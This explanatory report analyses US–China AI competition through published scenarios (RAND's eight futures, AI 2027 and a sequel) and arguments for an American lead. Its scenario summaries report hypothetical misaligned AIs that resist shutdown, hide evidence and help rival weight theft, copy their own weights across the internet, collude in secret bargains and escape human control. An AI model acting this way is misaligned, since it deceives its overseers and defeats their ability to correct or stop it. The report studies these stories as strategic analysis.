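# US–China AI competition: scenarios from managed rivalry to mutual destabilisation and binding restraint

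## The two powers, the three outcomes and the terms used

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Both governments expect the technology to bring wealth and military strength, and officials on each side worry about what the other will do with it. The contest was already public by 2017. That July, China's government announced that it aimed to be the global leader in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in the field would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists both in its account of a turn toward competition between states.

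Nearly a decade on, American companies are ahead, though analysts dispute by how much. This report considers three possible outcomes. In managed rivalry, the two powers go on competing while talks, warnings and informal rules limit the danger. In mutual destabilisation, each side's efforts to win, or to stop the other from winning, make sabotage, crisis and war more likely for both. In binding restraint, they accept legal limits, with some means of checking that each side complies. Which of these outcomes is possible depends a good deal on how the two countries build AI.

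### How the two countries build AI

Engineers train a model by feeding a huge volume of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, while a program repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to improve the network's output. A later stage of training rewards the model for finishing tasks correctly. The final numbers are called the model's weights. Training a frontier model takes months and tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The processing power of those chips is called compute.

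After training a model, the company deploys it by loading copies of the weights onto chips so that customers or its own staff can use it. Every answer uses compute, so a country short of chips may train a strong model and still struggle to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

Training a model is very expensive, but its weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to run and modify, and can't take them back later. These are called open-weight models. Engineers can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

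In the United States the main developers are private or publicly traded companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They mostly don't release the weights of their strongest models. The federal government buys their products, controls what chip makers may sell abroad and has so far regulated lightly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June 2026 executive order, attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with rules. The order asks developers for about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This is only a request, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order doesn't compel companies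 to share information about their latest models.

China's leading developers are also companies, not a single state laboratory. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and several of them publish the weights of their best models. But the state is more closely involved in the industry than it is in America. It sets national targets and steers bank lending, and since 2023 companies have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders, on security grounds, to avoid travel to the United States.

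Both industries depend on the same narrow supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC manufactures them, chiefly in Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims, and its most advanced production lines need machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which forbid a sale or require a licence for it, to keep the best chips and chip-making tools from China, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened these controls. Chinese companies therefore rely on Nvidia chips bought when the rules allowed, computing capacity rented abroad, and chips designed by Huawei and made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

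### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, uses the looser phrase "human-level cognitive abilities". Superintelligence means AI far more able than any person. Much of the strategic argument between the two countries concerns what would happen if one of them got there first.

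American official language departed from this usage on 22 September 2026, when President Trump announced that official documents would drop "artificial" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). An executive order then required the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the order and warns of confusion with the scientific term. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new terms keep the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition would seem to include spam filters. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition,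 so the meaning may change.

Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer, told the BBC that he doubts the name "super intelligence" will stick and thinks it exaggerates what current systems can do, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Beijing has kept "AI". The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 that the American side had announced the new bilateral talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them an AI dialogue.

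In a negotiation, an American official who offers to discuss limits on "Super Intelligence" might mean chatbots, hospital software or a machine that outthinks every human. A treaty that used the phrase without defining it could be read to cover nearly all AI or only systems that nobody has yet built.

### Is it an arms race?

Politicians and journalists often call the whole contest an arms race. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to. In an arms race, each rival builds up a particular class of weapon in response to the other's stock. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity, and is used in banks and clinics as well as in missiles. There is no stockpile to count, and a better diagnostic model in Shanghai doesn't leave a patient in Ohio worse off. Writers who still want to convey competition often say "technology race" instead. Some prefer to compare it to the Space Race, in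 which prestige was a major motive.

Other critics doubt that there is much of a race between the two countries even in this looser sense. One, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, says the story of a US–China race for global dominance is in significant respects a fiction. The critic argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that the Chinese framing of AI development differs from the Western one in important ways, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. The facts about secrecy also support this doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, does not yet find the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race.

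The criticism is right about the companies, but it goes too far if it means that the governments aren't competing. China's 2017 target was to lead. Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, places the US in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) identifies the arms-race framing as an argument against regulation in both countries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost nobody outside the West promotes it. The framing therefore has a political use, whether or not it is accurate. In the US, Senator Ted Cruz made the argument explicitly when he announced a hearing in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with European-style rules.

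The label "arms race" fits best in military applications. According to Hatz, scholars who reject it for AI as a whole still accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military AI. A drone that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention is a weapon, and one army's purchases give another army a reason to buy. Civil and military uses are hardest to separate in cyber operations, because a model built to write and repair software can also be useful to attackers. The June 2026 order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which Axios says exposed shocking security vulnerabilities.

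### What a scenario can and cannot show

A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, which planners use to test their plans. RAND, the American research institute, dates its early work on scenario analysis to the late 1950s and 1960s. RAND analyst Herman Kahn wrote about possible futures as if he were someone living in them. Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the 1970s, and governments now teach it to their officials.

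GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British government's science office, sets out a common procedure for building scenarios. A group lists the forces driving change, sorts them by importance and certainty, and picks two that are both important and uncertain. It treats each as an axis between opposite extremes. The axes cross to make four quadrants, and the group describes what life would be like in each. For the US–China contest, the axes might be how fast AI improves and how far the two governments trust each other. Planners can then ask how a policy, such as a ban on chip sales, would fare in all four worlds.

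A forecaster takes a narrow question with a deadline and puts a probability on the answer. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge anything more than plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate the odds. Forecasting models mostly project past trends on a fixed view of how the system works, as GO-Science observes, and they become less reliable over the longer term as the world changes. Scenarios allow for changes in the system, but they don't show which future is more likely.

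A combination of events can't be more probable than any one of the events in it. People tend to break this rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) set out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and it is easy to forget when a scenario is well written. Take a scenario in which Chinese agents steal an American model, the United States answers with a cyberattack, and the shock brings both sides to sign a treaty. If the theft has a 50% chance, and each later step has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a one in eight chance. Yet the three steps together may well feel more convincing than the theft alone, because each seems to explain the next.

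The evidence that scenario planning improves judgement is mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from Shell. There is better evidence on whether training in scenarios improves forecasting, a narrower skill. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount of training in probability, or no training. They then scored the volunteers' forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), on which a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Both kinds of training produced modest gains, with probability training helping more. Among people working alone, first-week forecasts averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. The questions stayed open for 102 days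 on average, so the experiment offers little guidance on ten-year scenarios.

A sensible compromise is to use both scenarios and forecasts. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose breaking a scenario into its driving forces and then into observable signals, turning those signals into questions that forecasters can answer, and revising the scenario as the answers come in. This method requires outcomes that an observer could recognise.

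### Telling the three outcomes apart

Outsiders can fairly easily observe whether the governments are talking, whether anyone is attacking AI facilities, and what the law requires.

| Outcome | State of talks | Attacks on AI facilities | Legal obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed rivalry | Regular contact; each side answers the other's warnings | Spying continues; destructive attacks are absent, or isolated and quickly contained | No binding limits on AI; informal rules and voluntary pledges |
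| Mutual destabilisation | Talks collapse, or serve mainly to deliver threats | Sabotage of data centres or chip plants, reprisals, preparations for strikes | None that either side trusts |
| Binding restraint | Standing contact over compliance and disputes | Rare, and both sides treat them as grave breaches | Ratified limits on AI systems or AI-enabled weapons, with some means of checking |

By these signs, the US–China relationship in autumn 2026 looked like a weak form of managed rivalry, because that year's summits had produced an agreement to keep talking about AI and neither country had accepted a legal limit on its frontier models. Signing a treaty would not by itself change this classification, because a state becomes bound through ratification, the domestic legal act that follows signature. American presidents have signed treaties that the Senate never approved.

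Deterrence is harder to classify because it could lead to either of two outcomes. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence, each power would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. If the threat worked, neither power would need to carry it out, and the result might look very much like managed rivalry. If it failed, the same policy would produce mutual destabilisation, the second row of the table, though the two cases could look identical until the first attack.

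A lasting lead by one country can occur within any of the three outcomes, so it is not a fourth. The United States could stay ahead while holding regular talks with China, or during a series of sabotage attacks that leave both countries worse off. A treaty might also preserve a lead by freezing both sides where they stand, and the weaker side would have good reason to notice this. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

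## What the published scenarios say and where they branch

Since April 2025 several research groups have published scenarios in which advanced AI changes the balance between the United States and China. Most suppose that someone builds AGI, but they differ on who builds it first, how far behind the other side is, and whether that side accepts being behind.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest set of scenarios, describing eight futures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story month by month and gives it two endings. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) starts from premises similar to those of *AI 2027* but puts three American companies close together in the lead.

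Other groups had somewhat different aims. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, set out five paths for AI in general, including one in which its abilities level off. The team, at the Centre for Future Generations, began with 25 factors that might shape AI's development, then used morphological analysis, listing the possible values of each factor and combining the ones that fit together. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge, but examines how US–China competition would change if it were imminent or already existed. OpenAI's scenario paper includes two economic variables, the amount of compute available and how widely people adopt AI.

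| Scenario set | Date | Method | Driving variables | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | July 2025 | Literature review; draft scenarios revised after 26 expert interviews | How centralised AGI development is; whom AGI empowers | Eight, two for each of four outcomes: the US gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or AGI development halts |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises, feedback from over 100 people | How fast AI automates AI research; whether people can control the result | Two: "race" and "slowdown" |
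| AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | One author's reworking of *AI 2027*, with help from its team | Number of leading US companies; whether a dangerous AI resists shutdown | One: an arms control treaty after a near-war |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | Expert consultation and morphological analysis | Selected from 25 initial factors | Five, including a plateau in AI's abilities |
| CNAS | August 2026 | Analysis that takes AGI as a premise | Whether AGI is imminent or already exists | Changes in US–China competition |

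### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues sort their futures by whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or fails to arrive because something stops it. They chose futures for the size of their consequences, regardless of likelihood, because even a small chance of disaster can justify preparation.

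In "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. AI favours attackers because it finds software flaws much more easily than it fixes them, so Washington takes direct control of its development. Foreign developers trail by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in putting it to use. Pavel and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the gap, including security tight enough to prevent theft and export controls that leave China short of compute. The United States then decides who gets access to AGI, much as it dominated world politics after the Soviet collapse. For this to happen, AGI has to do what its developers intend without undermining the American government's legitimacy at home, and rivals have to be too weak to challenge the result.

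In "Cold War 2", each government tries to deny the other chips and research, but both fail and the two countries end up with roughly equivalent AGI. They then compete to tie other nations to their own systems. Drones, autonomous submarines and AI-driven cyber tools operate around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a miscalculation could start a war. Neither side trusts the other enough to coordinate on safety, and AGI remains too expensive for any third country to catch up. RAND classifies this as a future that empowers America's adversaries because the United States loses its initial lead, though a planner in Beijing would presumably classify it differently.

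"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that causes large-scale damage to critical infrastructure. The shock leads to a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitors into countries' data centres. Both powers sign but secretly keep funding AGI research, though the treaty slows it considerably. Because inspections are patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of a violation, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or an unexplained jump in economic growth. Pavel and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma that could tip into mutual destruction. The scenario is in the grid's "halted" column, although the vignette describes a slowdown with secret programmes. Even this limited success requires the accident to come early and AGI to remain so hard to build that only a few parties need watching.

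In the first of the other five futures, a coalition of democracies shares AGI among its members and denies China the necessary chips. In the second, "The Wild Frontier", cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals and weakens every government. In the third, China gains the most by deploying AGI quickly across its own society and selling surveillance systems abroad, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. In the fourth, AGI systems coordinate with one another and escape human control. In the fifth, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is about to fall behind for good and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan.

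This last future starts from almost the same position as "The New '90s", with a growing American lead and China cut off from advanced chips. The two scenarios differ in whether Beijing is able and willing to act before the lead becomes permanent. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when sanctions helped persuade the Japanese government that war was better than decline. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy, which might hold it back. An American official who favours tight chip controls because they might lead to "The New '90s" therefore has to explain why they wouldn't lead to war instead.

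### The US–China thread in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it from older or smuggled chips. The Chinese leader decides to nationalise AI research. Officials begin merging the country's AI companies into a collective led by DeepCent and sending most new chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. In reality, no such merger had happened by autumn 2026.

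In the story, Chinese intelligence also has to decide when to steal OpenBrain's weights. It expects only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. Stealing early would get it a weaker model, but it may lose the chance if it waits. It waits for Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, and takes the weights in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because China has cut DeepCent's main site off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

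Even after the theft, DeepCent is working at only half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has too few chips. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, against 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together. DeepCent is nonetheless only two months behind, down from six a year earlier.

This smaller gap is more alarming than the old one because AI now does most of the research. *AI 2027* measures AI's contribution with a multiplier, which is the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the speed without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a six-month lag equals nine months of ordinary research. The multiplier rises to 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so a two-month lag then equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. American officials see a rival only weeks away, but although China has cut its lag by four months, the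 remaining lag represents much more research than the old one did.

Both governments respond by preparing for the rivalry to get worse. The White House considers seizing other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, and asks the Pentagon for plans to attack Chinese data centres. In Beijing, doves suggest another attempt at theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also has a clear interest in an arms control treaty because it expects to lose the race, but American diplomats don't pursue its overtures.

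The story branches that autumn. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Evidence of this leaks to the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using the model with China two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own goals, and both countries hand over more and more of their economies and armed forces to AI. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, eventually negotiate a peace deal and together design a single AI to replace them. The two governments think it will keep the peace, but it wipes out humanity.

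In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts down Agent-4, and the government pools American compute so that OpenBrain can keep its lead while building models that are easier to monitor. The two powers again reach a deal that their AIs have largely worked out. This time only the Chinese system is misaligned, and it secretly betrays Beijing in return for a share of resources in space. The Communist Party later falls, and the United States leads a world government.

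Both endings of *AI 2027* contain a US–China agreement. In one, the agreement helps to kill everyone; in the other, it leads to peace, though some people would object to who governs. In the story, the terms of the agreements matter far less than whether people control the AIs that design the enforcement system. The story works as an argument for or against a treaty only for readers who accept that premise.

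### What the multi-company sequel changes

The sequel, by a writer who signs only as Steven, starts from the observation that several American companies were close together at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. Its other main change corrects what Kokotajlo concedes is a flaw in the original, where Agent-4 does not try to resist when people decide to shut it down.

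In this version, China steals model weights twice. The first theft goes much as before. In October 2027, Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and hides the evidence. DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, cooperates with Agent-4 and uses what it learns to improve itself. China started the year more than six months behind but is ahead by November, and Washington doesn't know why.

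American officials order OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off after inconclusive tests suggest it is probably misaligned. They also begin to consider a bilateral pause with China and fund ways of verifying one. Beijing freezes its copies too, but many Chinese experts suspect that Washington condemned the model for refusing to serve American dominance. Agent-4 then spreads its own weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, and over a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI.

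A treaty follows within weeks. Until the parties can make chips that run only approved software, they rely on crude measures that inspectors can see for themselves. They shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres and hope that these hold less than 5% of the total. As in *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls and the AIs strike a secret bargain. Here the bargain gives the two misaligned systems three-quarters of space.

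In comments on the AI Futures Project page, Kokotajlo calls this course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He says the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar events often occur in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. Steven thought the deal could plausibly hold or collapse into war, and he chose the path where it holds largely because it was easier to model. The treaty at the end is therefore weak evidence that such a crisis would produce one.

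### Where the stories branch

The same few factors decide most of these scenarios, but they don't always lead to the same outcome. The clearest case is the size of the lead, which doesn't alone determine whether a country uses it to be cautious or to race faster. A gap of more than a year gives the United States lasting dominance in "The New '90s", while fear of such a gap drives China toward war in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". RAND's scenario with no gap is a tense stand-off. In *AI 2027*, the lead is only a matter of months, which becomes a reason to keep running a dangerous model. But America's much larger share of compute also makes the slowdown ending possible, because it gives the country some time to spare.

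Stealing a model's weights shortens the leader's advantage but may not eliminate it. After the first theft in *AI 2027*, China still depends on scarce chips, and the most immediate effects are cyberattacks and military movements near Taiwan. The second theft in the sequel reverses the order of the race, but only because the stolen system helps the thieves. In RAND's grid, stolen weights are one of several ways for AGI to spread beyond any government's control, along with open release and cheaper training. RAND says little there about retaliation. *AI 2027* is more useful on this point because it separates what the thief gains from how the victim reacts.

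The political response to a visible accident varies greatly depending on who suffers it. In the RAND scenario by Pavel and colleagues, a large malfunction alarms the whole international community, and a treaty follows. In the sequel, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The public is furious, and Congress passes a law that gives federal evaluators access to frontier weights and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. China isn't involved, and no treaty follows. This seems the more realistic account of a limited accident. The RAND scenario doesn't really explain why a disaster in one country would persuade the other to open its data centres, unless the damage crosses borders or both governments conclude that their own systems have the same fault.

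Both earlier sets of scenarios include a possible crisis over Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders discuss a blockade or an invasion in 2026, and the hawks among them raise the idea again in August 2027, when there seems to be no other way to close the chip gap. RAND treats Taiwan as the most likely place for AI competition to intersect with an older territorial dispute. Taiwan plays no part in the sequel, where the first strike hits a data centre in the Gulf. A conflict over AI could start in more places as American companies build more of their compute abroad.

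The belief that the other side is about to win can do as much damage as a real lead. Pavel and colleagues point out that perceptions of AGI's value, rather than its actual abilities, could set off a conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some support for this from RAND's crisis exercises, in which participants who thought AGI would reward whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response. Such beliefs are also hard to correct from outside. A company that announces a breakthrough to attract investors could frighten a foreign defence ministry, which has few ways to tell an inflated claim from a true one. Fear could instead encourage restraint if both sides came to fear the technology more than each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes this possibility in a formal model.

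A planner can't treat the probabilities of these branch points as independent, because a theft changes the size of the lead, and evidence of a large lead strengthens the belief that the race is nearly over.

### Few probabilities, and some missing endings

None of the three sets of scenarios described at length here gives probabilities for its endings. RAND's interviewers asked each expert which of several draft outcomes was most likely, but the published report has no tally of the answers. Kokotajlo and colleagues give probability distributions for technical milestones, such as the first AI that can outdo the best human programmers, but not for the theft or either deal. At publication, their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted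 the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even when it is unlikely.

The three works also lack a detailed picture of both governments prospering with AGI. Pavel and colleagues name a fifth outcome, in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries in proportion, but they fold it into other categories because, they argue, one side usually gains more. Their interviewees saw an early scenario called the "New Renaissance", in which AGI development continued under strict controls and science flourished, but it isn't among the final eight. In *AI 2027* and its sequel, the Chinese government never survives into the peace.

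The published scenarios also contain little about AI that improves slowly. RAND's team assumes from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development. Özcan and colleagues do include a plateau, but the Centre for Future Generations rejects business as usual, arguing that wide adoption of existing AI would change work and culture anyway. A plateau would still matter a great deal to the US–China contest, since a lead is worth less when followers have time to catch up.

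These works also don't test binding restraint in a form that diplomats would recognise. In RAND's only treaty between the two powers, inspections are weak and both sides cheat. The treaties in the AI Futures Project's stories last because a superhuman AI enforces them, except for a few months in the sequel when human inspectors monitor data centres that have been shut down. In the sequel, the major powers sign the treaty in December and it takes effect at the New Year, but the story doesn't explain how the US Senate would approve it in time.

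All of these scenario sets come from American or European organisations. They portray Chinese leaders as jealous rivals, thieves or frustrated negotiators, and the reasoning they give those leaders is outsiders' guesswork. The Chinese experts in the sequel are a partial exception, because their doubts about Washington's motives are reasonable given the evidence they have. Scenarios written in Beijing might well start from a different branch point, such as the American chip controls, which all of these scenarios treat as background.

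## The case for a lasting American lead

Many American officials and company leaders want something close to RAND's "The New '90s" scenario, in which the United States gets well ahead in AI and stays there. They argue that whichever country leads when AI becomes decisive will set the rules for everyone else, and that a democracy in that position would be less dangerous than an authoritarian state. Some add that a wide lead would give the country time to make AI safe, which it wouldn't have with a rival close behind.

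Advocates of an American lead mean different things by it. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets world standards and gets the economic and military benefits. It proposes cutting regulation, building data centres, selling American AI to allies and closing gaps in chip export controls. This argument would hold even if nobody built AGI, because it is largely about whose technology the rest of the world uses.

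President Trump puts the case more simply. In September 2026, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the day before. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In October he created a task force to keep the country in front. Its head, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. In November Trump told Southeast Asian leaders that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" (Head Topics' *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila*, 2026). He did not explain in any of these remarks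 what winning would mean.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had set out a much fuller version in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it complete military dominance. He wanted the United States and its allies to hold a lead of perhaps two years and use some of it to work on safety. Once China could see that it had lost, they would offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thought a treaty before then was fanciful, because either side could secretly break it and win within months.

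The best-known advocate among company leaders is Amodei, who made the case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides, if China could get millions of advanced chips, and "unipolar", at least for a time, if it couldn't. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, argued that America and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping the evasion of chip controls and the copying of American models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

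In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, one critic accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider contrary evidence. According to the newsletter's summary, China is only neck and neck with the United States in the second of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, yet the result is "authoritarian AI leadership". Amodei's earlier essay gives a reason for treating a tie as a loss. He thinks that at parity China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and that its large industrial base would help it take a commanding lead.

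### The argument in four premises

The argument for a decisive lead needs four premises:

1. AI progress can speed itself up, because AI does more and more of the research.
2. A small lead then becomes a large one.
3. A large lead converts into military and economic power.
4. The leader would use that power with restraint.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on all four. Amodei claims only that the second is possible. The Action Plan's argument does not depend on the first two, since a large share of the world market would be valuable even if AI improved slowly.

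### Does a small lead grow?

Engineers already use AI to write software and run experiments, so the first premise is true to some degree. It is unclear how strong the effect will get before something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds the research back. Amodei estimates that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year, compared with a factor of 1.68 in a paper his team published in 2020. But the industry also had far more money and staff by 2025, so the figures don't isolate AI's contribution to the speed-up.

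Even if progress accelerates, the American lead may not get longer, but each month of it will mean a larger gap in capability, as in *AI 2027*. If AI's ability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the American systems about 1.4 times as capable as China's. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes them eight times as capable.

That advantage may not last. If progress levels off, China reaches the same plateau six months later and the gap closes. The leader would have had those months to gain something lasting. For the lead to grow in time as well, something has to stop China from following at the same speed. Amodei emphasises chips for this reason, since a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI systems that do research.

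The record up to 2026 gives the second premise little support, because the American lead didn't widen by itself. Amodei judged in an essay that DeepSeek's model of December 2024 came close to American models seven to ten months older. About sixteen months after the essay, Anthropic still described Chinese developers as close behind. The company blames smuggled chips and copying, but self-acceleration may also have been too weak in those years to show.

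### Turning a lead into power

Cyber operations would probably benefit first, because an attacker can copy software without building a factory. Aschenbrenner suggests that early superintelligence could shut down the armed forces of a country that lacks it. Current systems can already break into some real targets. OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). But an isolated military network is a much harder target than a public website, and victims repair the damage and look for the flaw, so a successful attack might blind an opponent for only hours or days. That would matter much more if the attacker had forces ready to use the opening.

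Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of a lead in military technology with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the normal pace. At ten times that pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of normal progress, within the range he gives for the Gulf War. A six-month lead would equal only five years, and a two-month lead less than two. Aschenbrenner still thinks a lead of months could be decisive if it separated roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond that level. That depends on what such AI could invent, which nobody knows yet.

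The coalition in 1991 also had weapons and trained crews in the field, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A new design gives no such advantage until someone has tested it, built it in quantity and taught soldiers to use it. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015. AI could shorten the design work a lot, but the flight tests less. Small drones are a partial exception, since engineers in the Ukraine war have revised them within weeks. But an army needs them in huge numbers, and Chinese companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones.

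Economic output has the same problem. Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could raise growth to tens of percent a year, leaving other economies far behind within a decade at most. If the leader grows at 30% a year and its rival at 5%, the ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's rises more than eightfold in ten years, but only by about 50% in two. China also starts with the larger manufacturing sector, and Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If Amodei is right that China's industry would let it win from a tie, there is also reason to doubt that a modest American lead in software would be enough.

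The White House's Action Plan also identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI. An army or hospital system that takes three years to adopt a new model gains little from a six-month lead. The plan attributes the delay to distrust, complicated rules and unclear standards, and it calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing their use of AI with that of rivals.

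Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligent power could disarm a nuclear state by finding its submarines, sabotaging its forces with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. As an example of improving defences, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. That rate would not be enough against nuclear warheads, because the three missiles that got through could destroy three cities. The attacker would also rely on a first strike that it could never fully rehearse, and China could respond to better American sensors by building more missiles or preparing to launch on warning.

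A lead of several years, with the factories to exploit it, might well give the United States something like dominance, but a lead of several months probably wouldn't unless cyberattacks proved far more effective against nuclear forces than anyone has shown them to be.

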